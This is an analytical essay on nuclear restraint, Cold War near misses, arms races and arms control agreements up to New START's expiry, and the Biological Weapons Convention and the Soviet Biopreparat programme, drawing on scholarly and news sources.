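Surveys cast doubt on the strength of the nuclear taboo. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reported an experiment with about 750 Americans. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria, then chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers varied how likely each strike was to destroy the site. When the two were equally likely to work, a little under a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and that its opinions depend mostly on military usefulness.

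In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked participants to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier. The president could invade, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill 2 million. In both versions, about 59 per cent said they would approve if the president dropped it. Janina Dill joined them for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), which extended the experiments to Britain, France and Israel and again found that many people would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than a conventional one.

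These findings weaken the claim that ordinary people regard nuclear use as unthinkable. They do less to weaken Tannenwald's account of decisions by presidents and their advisers, who faced angry allies and real consequences that people answering questions about an imaginary war do not. But Nixon's decision depended on his fear of public outrage, and the surveys suggest that a president who could present a nuclear strike as saving American soldiers might face less outrage than Nixon expected.

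### Five near misses

The taboo and deterrence mainly concern deliberate decisions. They offer weaker protection when officers believe that the other side has already attacked.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the charges, but nobody told the submarine commanders. In the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) write that B-59 had three nuclear torpedoes and that three of its officers could agree to fire them without an order from Moscow.

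According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, the most dangerous moment came at night, after exhausted batteries had forced the submarine to surface. American planes flew low over it, dazzled the crew with searchlights and fired cannon past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, the only one aboard by the Archive's count, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

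All of this comes from people's memories. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. In his only known public account, from 1997, Arkhipov avoided the question of nuclear use, and the other crew members who described the order were not on the conning tower to hear the exchange. In an earlier version, which Lewis and colleagues follow, Savitsky's outburst happened underwater, while the depth charges were exploding. It seems likely that Savitsky panicked and fairly likely that he called for the torpedo, but how close he came to firing it is much less certain.

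In November 1979, somebody left an exercise tape in the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and the system reported a Soviet nuclear attack. Staff checked the early-warning radars directly and found no sign of one. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. According to Lewis and colleagues, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. A minute before he was due to inform President Carter, he learned in a third call that no other system had detected them.

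The evidence for the failures is strong. Congress's auditors investigated NORAD's warning system, two senators wrote a report on the false alarms, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the 1979 incident. In both cases, an independent set of sensors designed as a safeguard worked as intended. Less reassuringly, the warning system failed again within months of the tape, even though NORAD had tightened its rules in 1980.

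**Petrov, September 1983.** Shortly after midnight, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering someone else's shift, was supposed to tell his superiors at once, since they would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not confirm the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited another 15 to 20 minutes to learn that he was right. He later thought that sunlight reflected towards the satellite might have caused the error.

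The details come largely from interviews Petrov gave many years later. Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion. A Soviet general who had run nuclear command and control said that false alarms were frequent, which suggests his colleagues had reason to distrust the warnings.

**Able Archer, November 1983.** Six weeks later NATO ran Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack through an operation called RYAN, and it feared that NATO would disguise an attack as an exercise. Soviet air forces in eastern Europe raised their alert level. American officials had removed President Reagan from the exercise beforehand because they worried about how Moscow would interpret his participation, and the exercise ended on schedule. Oleg Gordievsky, a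 Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, told the West how alarmed Moscow had been.

Of the four Cold War cases, Able Archer has the weakest evidence. Russia has released no records of how the Soviet leadership reacted, and General Andrian Danilevich, then on the Soviet General Staff, said that nobody there had believed a strike was imminent. No public record shows that anyone proposed a launch.

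In January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators took it for a possible missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice had not reached the operators. The warning reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Tracking soon showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence of how serious the alarm was, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have wanted to look in command. Russia was not in a crisis with another country, which gave its officers less reason to believe the warning.

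### Prudence or luck

Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They emphasize individuals who departed from protocol. Petrov is their best-known example. A less familiar one is Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, who received a coded telephone signal in November 1962 that meant a Soviet attack was imminent. He guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested the agent who was supposed to send it, and he told nobody in London.

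Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has argued elsewhere that officials and scholars overestimate how well governments can control nuclear crises, because they learn about the crises that ended well and credit the outcome to good management. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 illustrates this point, since the brigade had four submarines at sea and its only chief of staff happened to be on that one.

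Scott Sagan reached a similar conclusion about organisations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which compared two theories. According to the first, well-run organisations can make dangerous technology very safe through training, discipline and back-up systems. According to the second, normal accidents theory, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose many parts interact quickly and unexpectedly, and extra safeguards can themselves cause failures. Sagan found that the American nuclear record fitted the second theory better than he had expected. The 1979 alarm is a good example, because a tape made to train people to respond to an attack caused it.

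Another of his examples occurred on the same day as the B-59 incident, when an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska and Soviet fighters chased it. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because the higher alert level had changed their weapons. As Sagan points out, only the discipline of each pilot, alone in his cockpit, was then left to prevent nuclear use.

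Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, disagrees. In *"On the Brink" – Really?* (2017) he examined 37 reported nuclear crises and technical incidents and concluded that humanity had not narrowly escaped nuclear war. He credits prudent leaders and effective controls. Mueller makes the same case by pointing to failed predictions. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that several nuclear weapons were certain to go off within ten years, and the political theorist Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller writes that either people have been extraordinarily lucky or the risks "have been overstated".

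In *How Dangerous?*, a chapter published by the Cato Institute, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) shares some of this scepticism, particularly about rogue states and terrorists, but not the confidence. He thinks that nobody knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war, and that declassified documents show the Cold War crises were more dangerous than people realised.

Part of the dispute is whether a sensible officer counts as a safeguard or as luck. In another invented example, a false alarm leads to a launch only if three people in a row believe it, and in quiet times each has a 10 per cent chance of believing it. One alarm in a thousand then leads to a launch, and twenty such alarms carry a total risk of about 2 per cent. Tertrais could fairly say that this system works. In a severe crisis, when all three expect an attack, each might have a 50 per cent chance of believing the alarm.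 A single alarm would then have a one in eight chance of leading to a launch.

On this view, the incidents of 1979, 1980 and 1995 were less dangerous than they sound, since they happened outside an acute crisis and several people would have had to make the same mistake. Petrov's alarm came at a time of greater tension, but he too was one of several people in the chain. October 1962 was more dangerous because frightened people at the bottom of the chain had control of nuclear weapons, and several things went wrong on the same day. The Bennett chapter on assessing nuclear risk, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also separates the two kinds of danger. It lists 12 cases in which leaders used, seriously contemplated or might have considered using nuclear weapons, and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

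### Threats and crises since 2022

President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert a few days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, and that September he said his threat to use every available weapon was not a bluff. President Biden said in October that the risk of "Armageddon" was higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. In November the Russian army retreated from the city of Kherson, and in August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, invaded part of Russia's Kursk region. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon on either occasion.

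Each explanation could account for why Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The United States warned of catastrophic consequences, though it had no treaty duty to defend Ukraine. China and India, whose goodwill Russia needed, both spoke out against nuclear threats or use. A nuclear strike on a long, thinly held front might also have achieved little. Russia's threats probably helped it, since they made Western governments slower to send certain weapons, and other governments may have concluded that nuclear threats can work.

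Two recent incidents tested nuclear deterrence between neighbours India and Pakistan. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan, which did not retaliate. In May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets inside Pakistan and the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. On the last day India hit an air base near the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials said that the body in charge of those weapons would meet, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. A ceasefire followed within hours. President Trump claimed to have prevented a nuclear war, while India insisted that the two armies had settled the matter directly. Nuclear deterrence didn't prevent air strikes deep inside a nuclear-armed state, though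 the public evidence does not show that either side prepared to use a nuclear weapon.

In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, as in Korea and Vietnam, only one side had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them. American conventional superiority is enough to explain why they were not used against Iran, without a taboo on nuclear use.

### The four questions

Leaders had almost nothing to gain from striking another nuclear power first, so not doing so was mainly self-interest. Some generals did expect a real military advantage from using nuclear weapons against North Korea, China in the early 1950s or North Vietnam, but governments chose not to use them. These cases are better evidence that states can restrain themselves, although the advantage may have been smaller than the generals thought.

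No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but states have been less successful at reducing the danger. They still have thousands of warheads (see the next section), and Russia and the United States can still launch some of theirs within minutes of a warning. The two countries could remove much of the risk of war by mistake without giving up deterrence, but they have not done so. The failure of rivals to agree on such precautions is the best support for the incapacity premise.

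Nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945 for several reasons, most of which are likely to last only under certain conditions. Deterrence depends on submarines staying hidden and leaders staying calm. The taboo depends on leaders who either believe in it or fear those who do, and the surveys suggest that public support for it is shallow. Neither deterrence nor the taboo depended on an authority above states. It is harder to say how much luck contributed, because the same events look like luck or good judgement depending on what one thinks another officer would have done in the same position.

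The closest call almost certainly came in October 1962. Even then, several more things would have had to go wrong for a torpedo fired at sea to start a war between the superpowers, but leaders on both sides had already put their forces on higher alert and did not know what was happening on B-59.

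## Arms races and arms control from the Dreadnought to New START

Two rivals that arm out of fear of each other can both end up poorer and no safer. Arms control is the attempt to avoid this by agreement. States have agreed to limit their weapons several times in the past century, but the agreements usually covered only some kinds of weapon, and most have ended.

### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to protect itself still frightens its neighbours, who cannot be sure what it will do with the weapons. If they arm in response, the state is no safer than before and has a reason to arm again. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Jervis later argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

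Even missile defences can cause alarm, because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might attack first and then stop the few missiles its victim had left. In 2026 China and Russia warned that Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, would have "serious negative consequences for international security", as the South China Morning Post reported in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat*.

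Richardson, whose model of wars Clauset tested, also devised a model of arms races. Each year a state changes its stock of arms by ky − ax + g, where x is its own stock and y is its rival's. Here k measures alarm at the rival's arms, a measures the burden of paying for its own, and g is a standing grievance. Two identical states with k = 0.5, a = 0.6 and g = 10 settle at 100 each, where the pressures to add and to cut are equal. If k rises to 0.7, alarm always exceeds the burden and both stocks grow without limit. The model leaves out deliberate choice, so it forecasts poorly, but it shows why reducing alarm can matter as much as reducing weapons.

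### Battleships before 1914

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and was faster than any of them. It also made Britain's large lead in older ships worth much less, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a German fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it, and in 1908 Germany began ordering four large modern ships a year.

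In 1909 British ministers suspected that Germany was secretly stockpiling guns and turrets to build ships faster than it had announced. After a public campaign, the government ordered eight large ships in one year. The suspicion turned out to be exaggerated. By August 1914 Britain had 29 modern capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Germany had 17.

Britain and Germany tried to negotiate. When the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin in 1912, Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a continental war, and Britain would not give one. Germany also turned down a British proposal for a year's pause in warship building. The race slowed mainly because Germany began spending more on its army. The fleet Germany had spent heavily to build did not deter Britain and had pushed it closer to France and Russia.

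### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets. At a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by offering to scrap ships his own country was still building. Five powers signed a treaty in February 1922.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
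|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total capital ship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. It also limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and the signatories agreed to stop building them for ten years, with a few exceptions. It did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. In 1930 the same three countries agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines too.

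Many Japanese naval officers regarded the ratio as an insult. Japan's government decided that it wanted to expand more than it wanted the treaty and gave notice in December 1934, which ended the Washington limits at the end of 1936. The limits had lasted about 14 years and had restrained countries that later fought each other. Japan then built the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and hid its true size from the other navies.

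### From SALT to New START

The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. The Soviet one kept growing until 1986, when the world total reached about 70,000. The main agreements between the two countries were these:

| Agreement | In force | What it capped | How each side checked the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1972–77 | Missile launchers, at about 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet | Satellites |
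| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Missile defences, at two sites each and later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites |
| INF | 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, at zero | Inspections until 2001, and a permanent watch on one factory in each country |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, inspections and exchanges of data, including from missile tests |
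| SORT | 2003–11 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each | No system of its own |
| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

SALT I limited launchers because satellites could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads its missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted several warheads to each missile. The world total rose from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1972 to 70,000 in 1986, so SALT I can hardly count as disarmament.

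The ABM Treaty dealt directly with the security dilemma. By agreeing to stay almost undefended against missiles, each side assured the other that a retaliatory strike would get through. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002, arguing that the United States needed protection against smaller hostile states. In 2018 President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence, including the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia claims to have flown it 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025 (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

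The INF Treaty was the first of these agreements to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States left in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned. START I and its successors reduced strategic forces, the long-range weapons each country could use to strike the other's homeland. In 1990 each side had about 10,000 strategic warheads under START's counting rules.

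### What is left after New START

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, but inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed strategic warheads, one below the cap, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* fact sheet.

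Russia offered to keep to New START's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it never got an answer, according to the Vietnamese news report *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (VietNamNet). In an interview for Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a Russian envoy in Geneva blamed the United States' wish to use its capacity to add warheads quickly, but Sputnik is Russian state media and the account is self-serving. The Trump administration says that any new agreement has to include China. When New START expired, there was reportedly a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months, according to the arms control analysts Lewis and Stein in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026).

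Those six months ended in August. No legal limit now applies to the size of either country's strategic forces, and it is hard to tell whether both still informally keep to the old caps, because the treaty's data exchanges have ended. The two countries still carry out some Cold War measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, such as telling each other about missile launches in advance.

The table shows estimates for January 2026 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026).

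| Country | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

SIPRI's figures for deployed Russian and US warheads are above New START's limit of 1,550, but this does not show that either country broke it. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, while SIPRI counts the weapons kept at bomber bases.

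The world total of nuclear warheads is about 83 per cent below its peak. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 during 2025, and Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

China accounted for only about 20 of the new warheads, but it has been building launchers much faster. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though most of its warheads were in storage. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be about a quarter of the present stockpile of either Russia or the United States. China therefore says that the other two should make deep cuts before it accepts limits.

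On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. They repeated the 1980s statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they announced no concrete arms control agreement. Jeffrey Lewis has suggested that China could accept New START's cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has.

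The future of nuclear testing is also unsettled. The test ban treaty of 1996 has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would start testing again. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device since India and Pakistan in 1998, but the Shenzhen summit produced no agreement to keep other countries from testing.

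### Why agreements are so rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit arms, though both sides would save money, because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for the shortage of arms control, but a state that intends to comply could ease that fear by accepting inspections if they did not carry this risk.

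In their model, one state can secretly start a weapons programme and another tries to detect it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep its word when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement could be worth to the first state, G is what it would gain from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

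Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is then 5, and the first state complies only if τ is at least 44 per cent. If satellites and spies bring τ to that level, the states don't need inspectors. If they bring it to only 20 per cent, inspectors have to make up the difference. But if inspections that raise τ to 35 per cent would already reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection suits both sides and they make no agreement.

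The model also suggests why abolishing nuclear weapons is harder than limiting them. A few hidden warheads would matter far more if the other side had none than if it had a hundred, so abolition needs much stricter inspection than limits do. Bostrom cites the superpowers' failure to disarm as evidence that states coordinate badly. Under the model, they may have been unable to find a form of disarmament that was safe for both.

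Coe and Vaynman support the theory with evidence from three periods:

- Between the world wars, states could monitor battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Aircraft and armies were different, since a civilian factory could switch to bombers. Inspections could have worked there, as they had in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused them. In 1932 the Admiralty feared that they would reveal that its war stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level".
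- During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, and the similar SALT I succeeded after satellites had improved. In the INF talks the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The two sides settled on close monitoring of one factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of others.
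- Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the evidence is fairly broad. The Iraqi case seems the strongest, because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. In the INF case it is harder to separate the effect of the new inspection plan from that of the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations anyway.

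The race before 1914 fits the theory less well. Battleships were about as easy to count in 1912 as in 1922, but Britain and Germany reached no agreement. The scare of 1909 supports the theory a little, because it shows that Britain did not fully trust its count of German ships. But the talks of 1912 failed over neutrality.

Political motives also explain the end of agreements better than concerns about inspection do. Fear of spying was not why Japan left the naval treaties. Russia's suspension of New START is a mixed case. Putin complained that Americans wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them. That is the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, though it may have been a pretext.

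One solution would be a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could work if both sides trusted the inspector, but the infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq makes such trust difficult.

### Does arms control work only when it matters least?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals hostile enough to need arms control cannot agree on it. Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) argues that a century of agreements has repeatedly left the United States at a disadvantage. Even Brookings' more sympathetic *Future of Arms Control* (2016) accepts that Cold War agreements did little to limit the number of weapons.

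The timing supports Gray's argument. Arsenals grew throughout the 1970s, the deep cuts came as the Cold War ended, and New START's inspections did not survive the war in Ukraine. Much of the reduction also happened outside treaties. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty has ever limited. *Rethinking the Unthinkable Arms Control in the 21st Century* (2019) recounts that many supporters of binding treaties decided in the 1990s that voluntary measures and joint projects could reduce the danger faster. Britain and France have roughly halved their arsenals since the Cold War, though no treaty required it.

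But Gray's argument goes too far. The superpowers signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty during the Vietnam War, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. In 1987, before anyone knew that the Cold War was about to end, they signed the INF Treaty, which removed missiles that could have reached European capitals within minutes. War on the Rocks also concludes from a wider set of cases that arms control is possible in both tense and calm periods. Rivals can reach agreements because each side can want them for its own reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time.

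Washington and Moscow did cut their arsenals by more than four fifths with no authority above them, and anyone who thinks states can never reverse an arms race has to explain that. The treaties probably deserve part of the credit, since they gave each government reason to believe the other was cutting too. Russia broke some agreements, but writers for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences argue that American verification and timely responses helped prevent it from gaining a clear military advantage.

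No one can say precisely how much of the fall the treaties caused. The end of the Cold War and the Soviet economic collapse would have produced large cuts anyway, though perhaps slower and more easily reversed ones. A country with 30,000 warheads also loses almost no security by giving up the first thousand, and neither the United States nor Russia has come close to giving up its ability to destroy the other.

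### The four questions

Some of this restraint required sacrifice. Navies gave up battleships they wanted, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. But SALT I mostly froze forces that were already large enough, and governments found it easiest to give up surplus weapons. A government would have made only modest gains by breaking most of these agreements, partly because governments avoided agreements under which cheating would have been decisive.

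Arms control has had limited results relative to the danger. States slowed one naval race and reversed the largest nuclear one, but more than 12,000 warheads remain, about 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert. The cuts reduced the damage a full nuclear war would do, but such a war would still not be survivable for the countries fighting it.

The treaties between the two superpowers held mainly because of self-interest, helped by satellites and later by inspection. No higher authority enforced them, and each side's main sanction was to start building weapons again. That was enough for two countries of similar strength but may not be enough for three, because an American arsenal large enough to match Russia and China together would look threatening to each of them.

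Arms control failed in 1912 and again in 1936, when the naval treaties collapsed. It nearly failed in November 1983, the month of the Able Archer exercise, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks. The talks resumed little more than a year later. Both governments still wanted an agreement, and they signed a treaty in 1987.

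## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme that broke it

The treaties between the superpowers left both with large nuclear arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, completely bans weapons that spread disease or natural poisons among people, animals or crops. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Even so, nobody has proved that any state has used a biological weapon in war since 1945.

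### How the ban came about

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of bacteriological weapons in war but not their production, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The United States started a biological weapons programme in 1943 and continued it after the war.

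On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. His officials had argued that the weapons were slow and hard to control, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also thought the United States had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon of mass destruction, because it would help weak states more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have preferred to keep the option. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

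In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty to ban both, but gave way in 1971. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It now binds 189 countries, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026).

Members of the Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes. They also may not have equipment for delivering these as weapons, and they had nine months to destroy any banned agents, toxins or equipment they already had. The ban does not mention use, because the Geneva Protocol covered it, but members agreed in 1996 that the Convention rules out use too.

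The ban depends on purpose, so the same bacterial culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. This is one reason the Convention has no inspectors. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that a visitor cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme, because both use the same equipment and processes. The Soviet Union also refused foreign inspections on principle in 1972. American officials accepted a treaty without inspections partly because the United States had already given up the weapons and would lose little if others cheated.

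A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China each had a veto there, so each could block action against itself. Fluegel describes the Convention as in effect "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### Biopreparat

The fullest account of the violation is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by the arms control specialists Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They interviewed former Soviet scientists and used papers that Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official, had kept. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the Convention, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, helped persuade the leadership that it needed modern genetics for the next generation of weapons. In 1973 the leadership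 secretly ordered a much larger programme, and in 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business.

Biopreparat ran several dozen institutes and factories, and the defence ministry had its own laboratories and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, told the US Congress that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people, over half of them at Biopreparat. Some specialists think he exaggerated parts of his account, but nobody seriously doubts that tens of thousands took part. The programme worked on the agents that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its military laboratories worked on smallpox as a weapon even though the Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate the disease and donated huge quantities of vaccine to it.

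Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe two cover stories. The public was told that the institutes were modernising Soviet biotechnology. Staff who needed to know that the work was military were told that it was purely defensive, and only a few learned its real purpose. Many of those few believed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If he is right, a deception meant to waste Soviet money helped to cause the Soviet violation.

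### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected that a military laboratory in the city had released the spores, and in March 1980 it asked Moscow for an explanation. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, at first found the Soviet account plausible.

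Meselson could test it in 1992, when Russia let him bring a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden their notes and tissue samples. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that these samples showed the victims had inhaled the spores. The team also interviewed families, visited the cemetery and obtained a list of the dead that officials had drawn up to pay compensation. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

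Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then plotted where the patients had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern, and the team concluded that spores had escaped from the laboratory.

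The study established where the anthrax came from but not what the laboratory was doing with it. A defensive laboratory could also have had an accident, so proof of a weapons programme had to come from people who had worked in it.

### Defectors, an admission and three-country inspections

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. Kataev's papers include a report on the programme that Gorbachev received that month. The two governments did not complain to the Security Council or accuse him publicly. They were negotiating with him about German unification and nuclear arms, and did not want to weaken him.

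In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They left convinced that the institutes had worked on weapons, but their hosts denied it. That December a Soviet team toured former American weapons sites. Alibek, a member of the team, later wrote that the abandoned buildings convinced him that the Americans really had ended their weapons programme. He moved to the United States the following year, where he confirmed what Pasechnik had told the British and added to it.

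The Soviet Union had collapsed by then. President Yeltsin admitted the programme to President Bush in early 1992, banned it by decree in April, and told a newspaper in May that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let each other's experts visit civilian biological sites, with military sites to follow.

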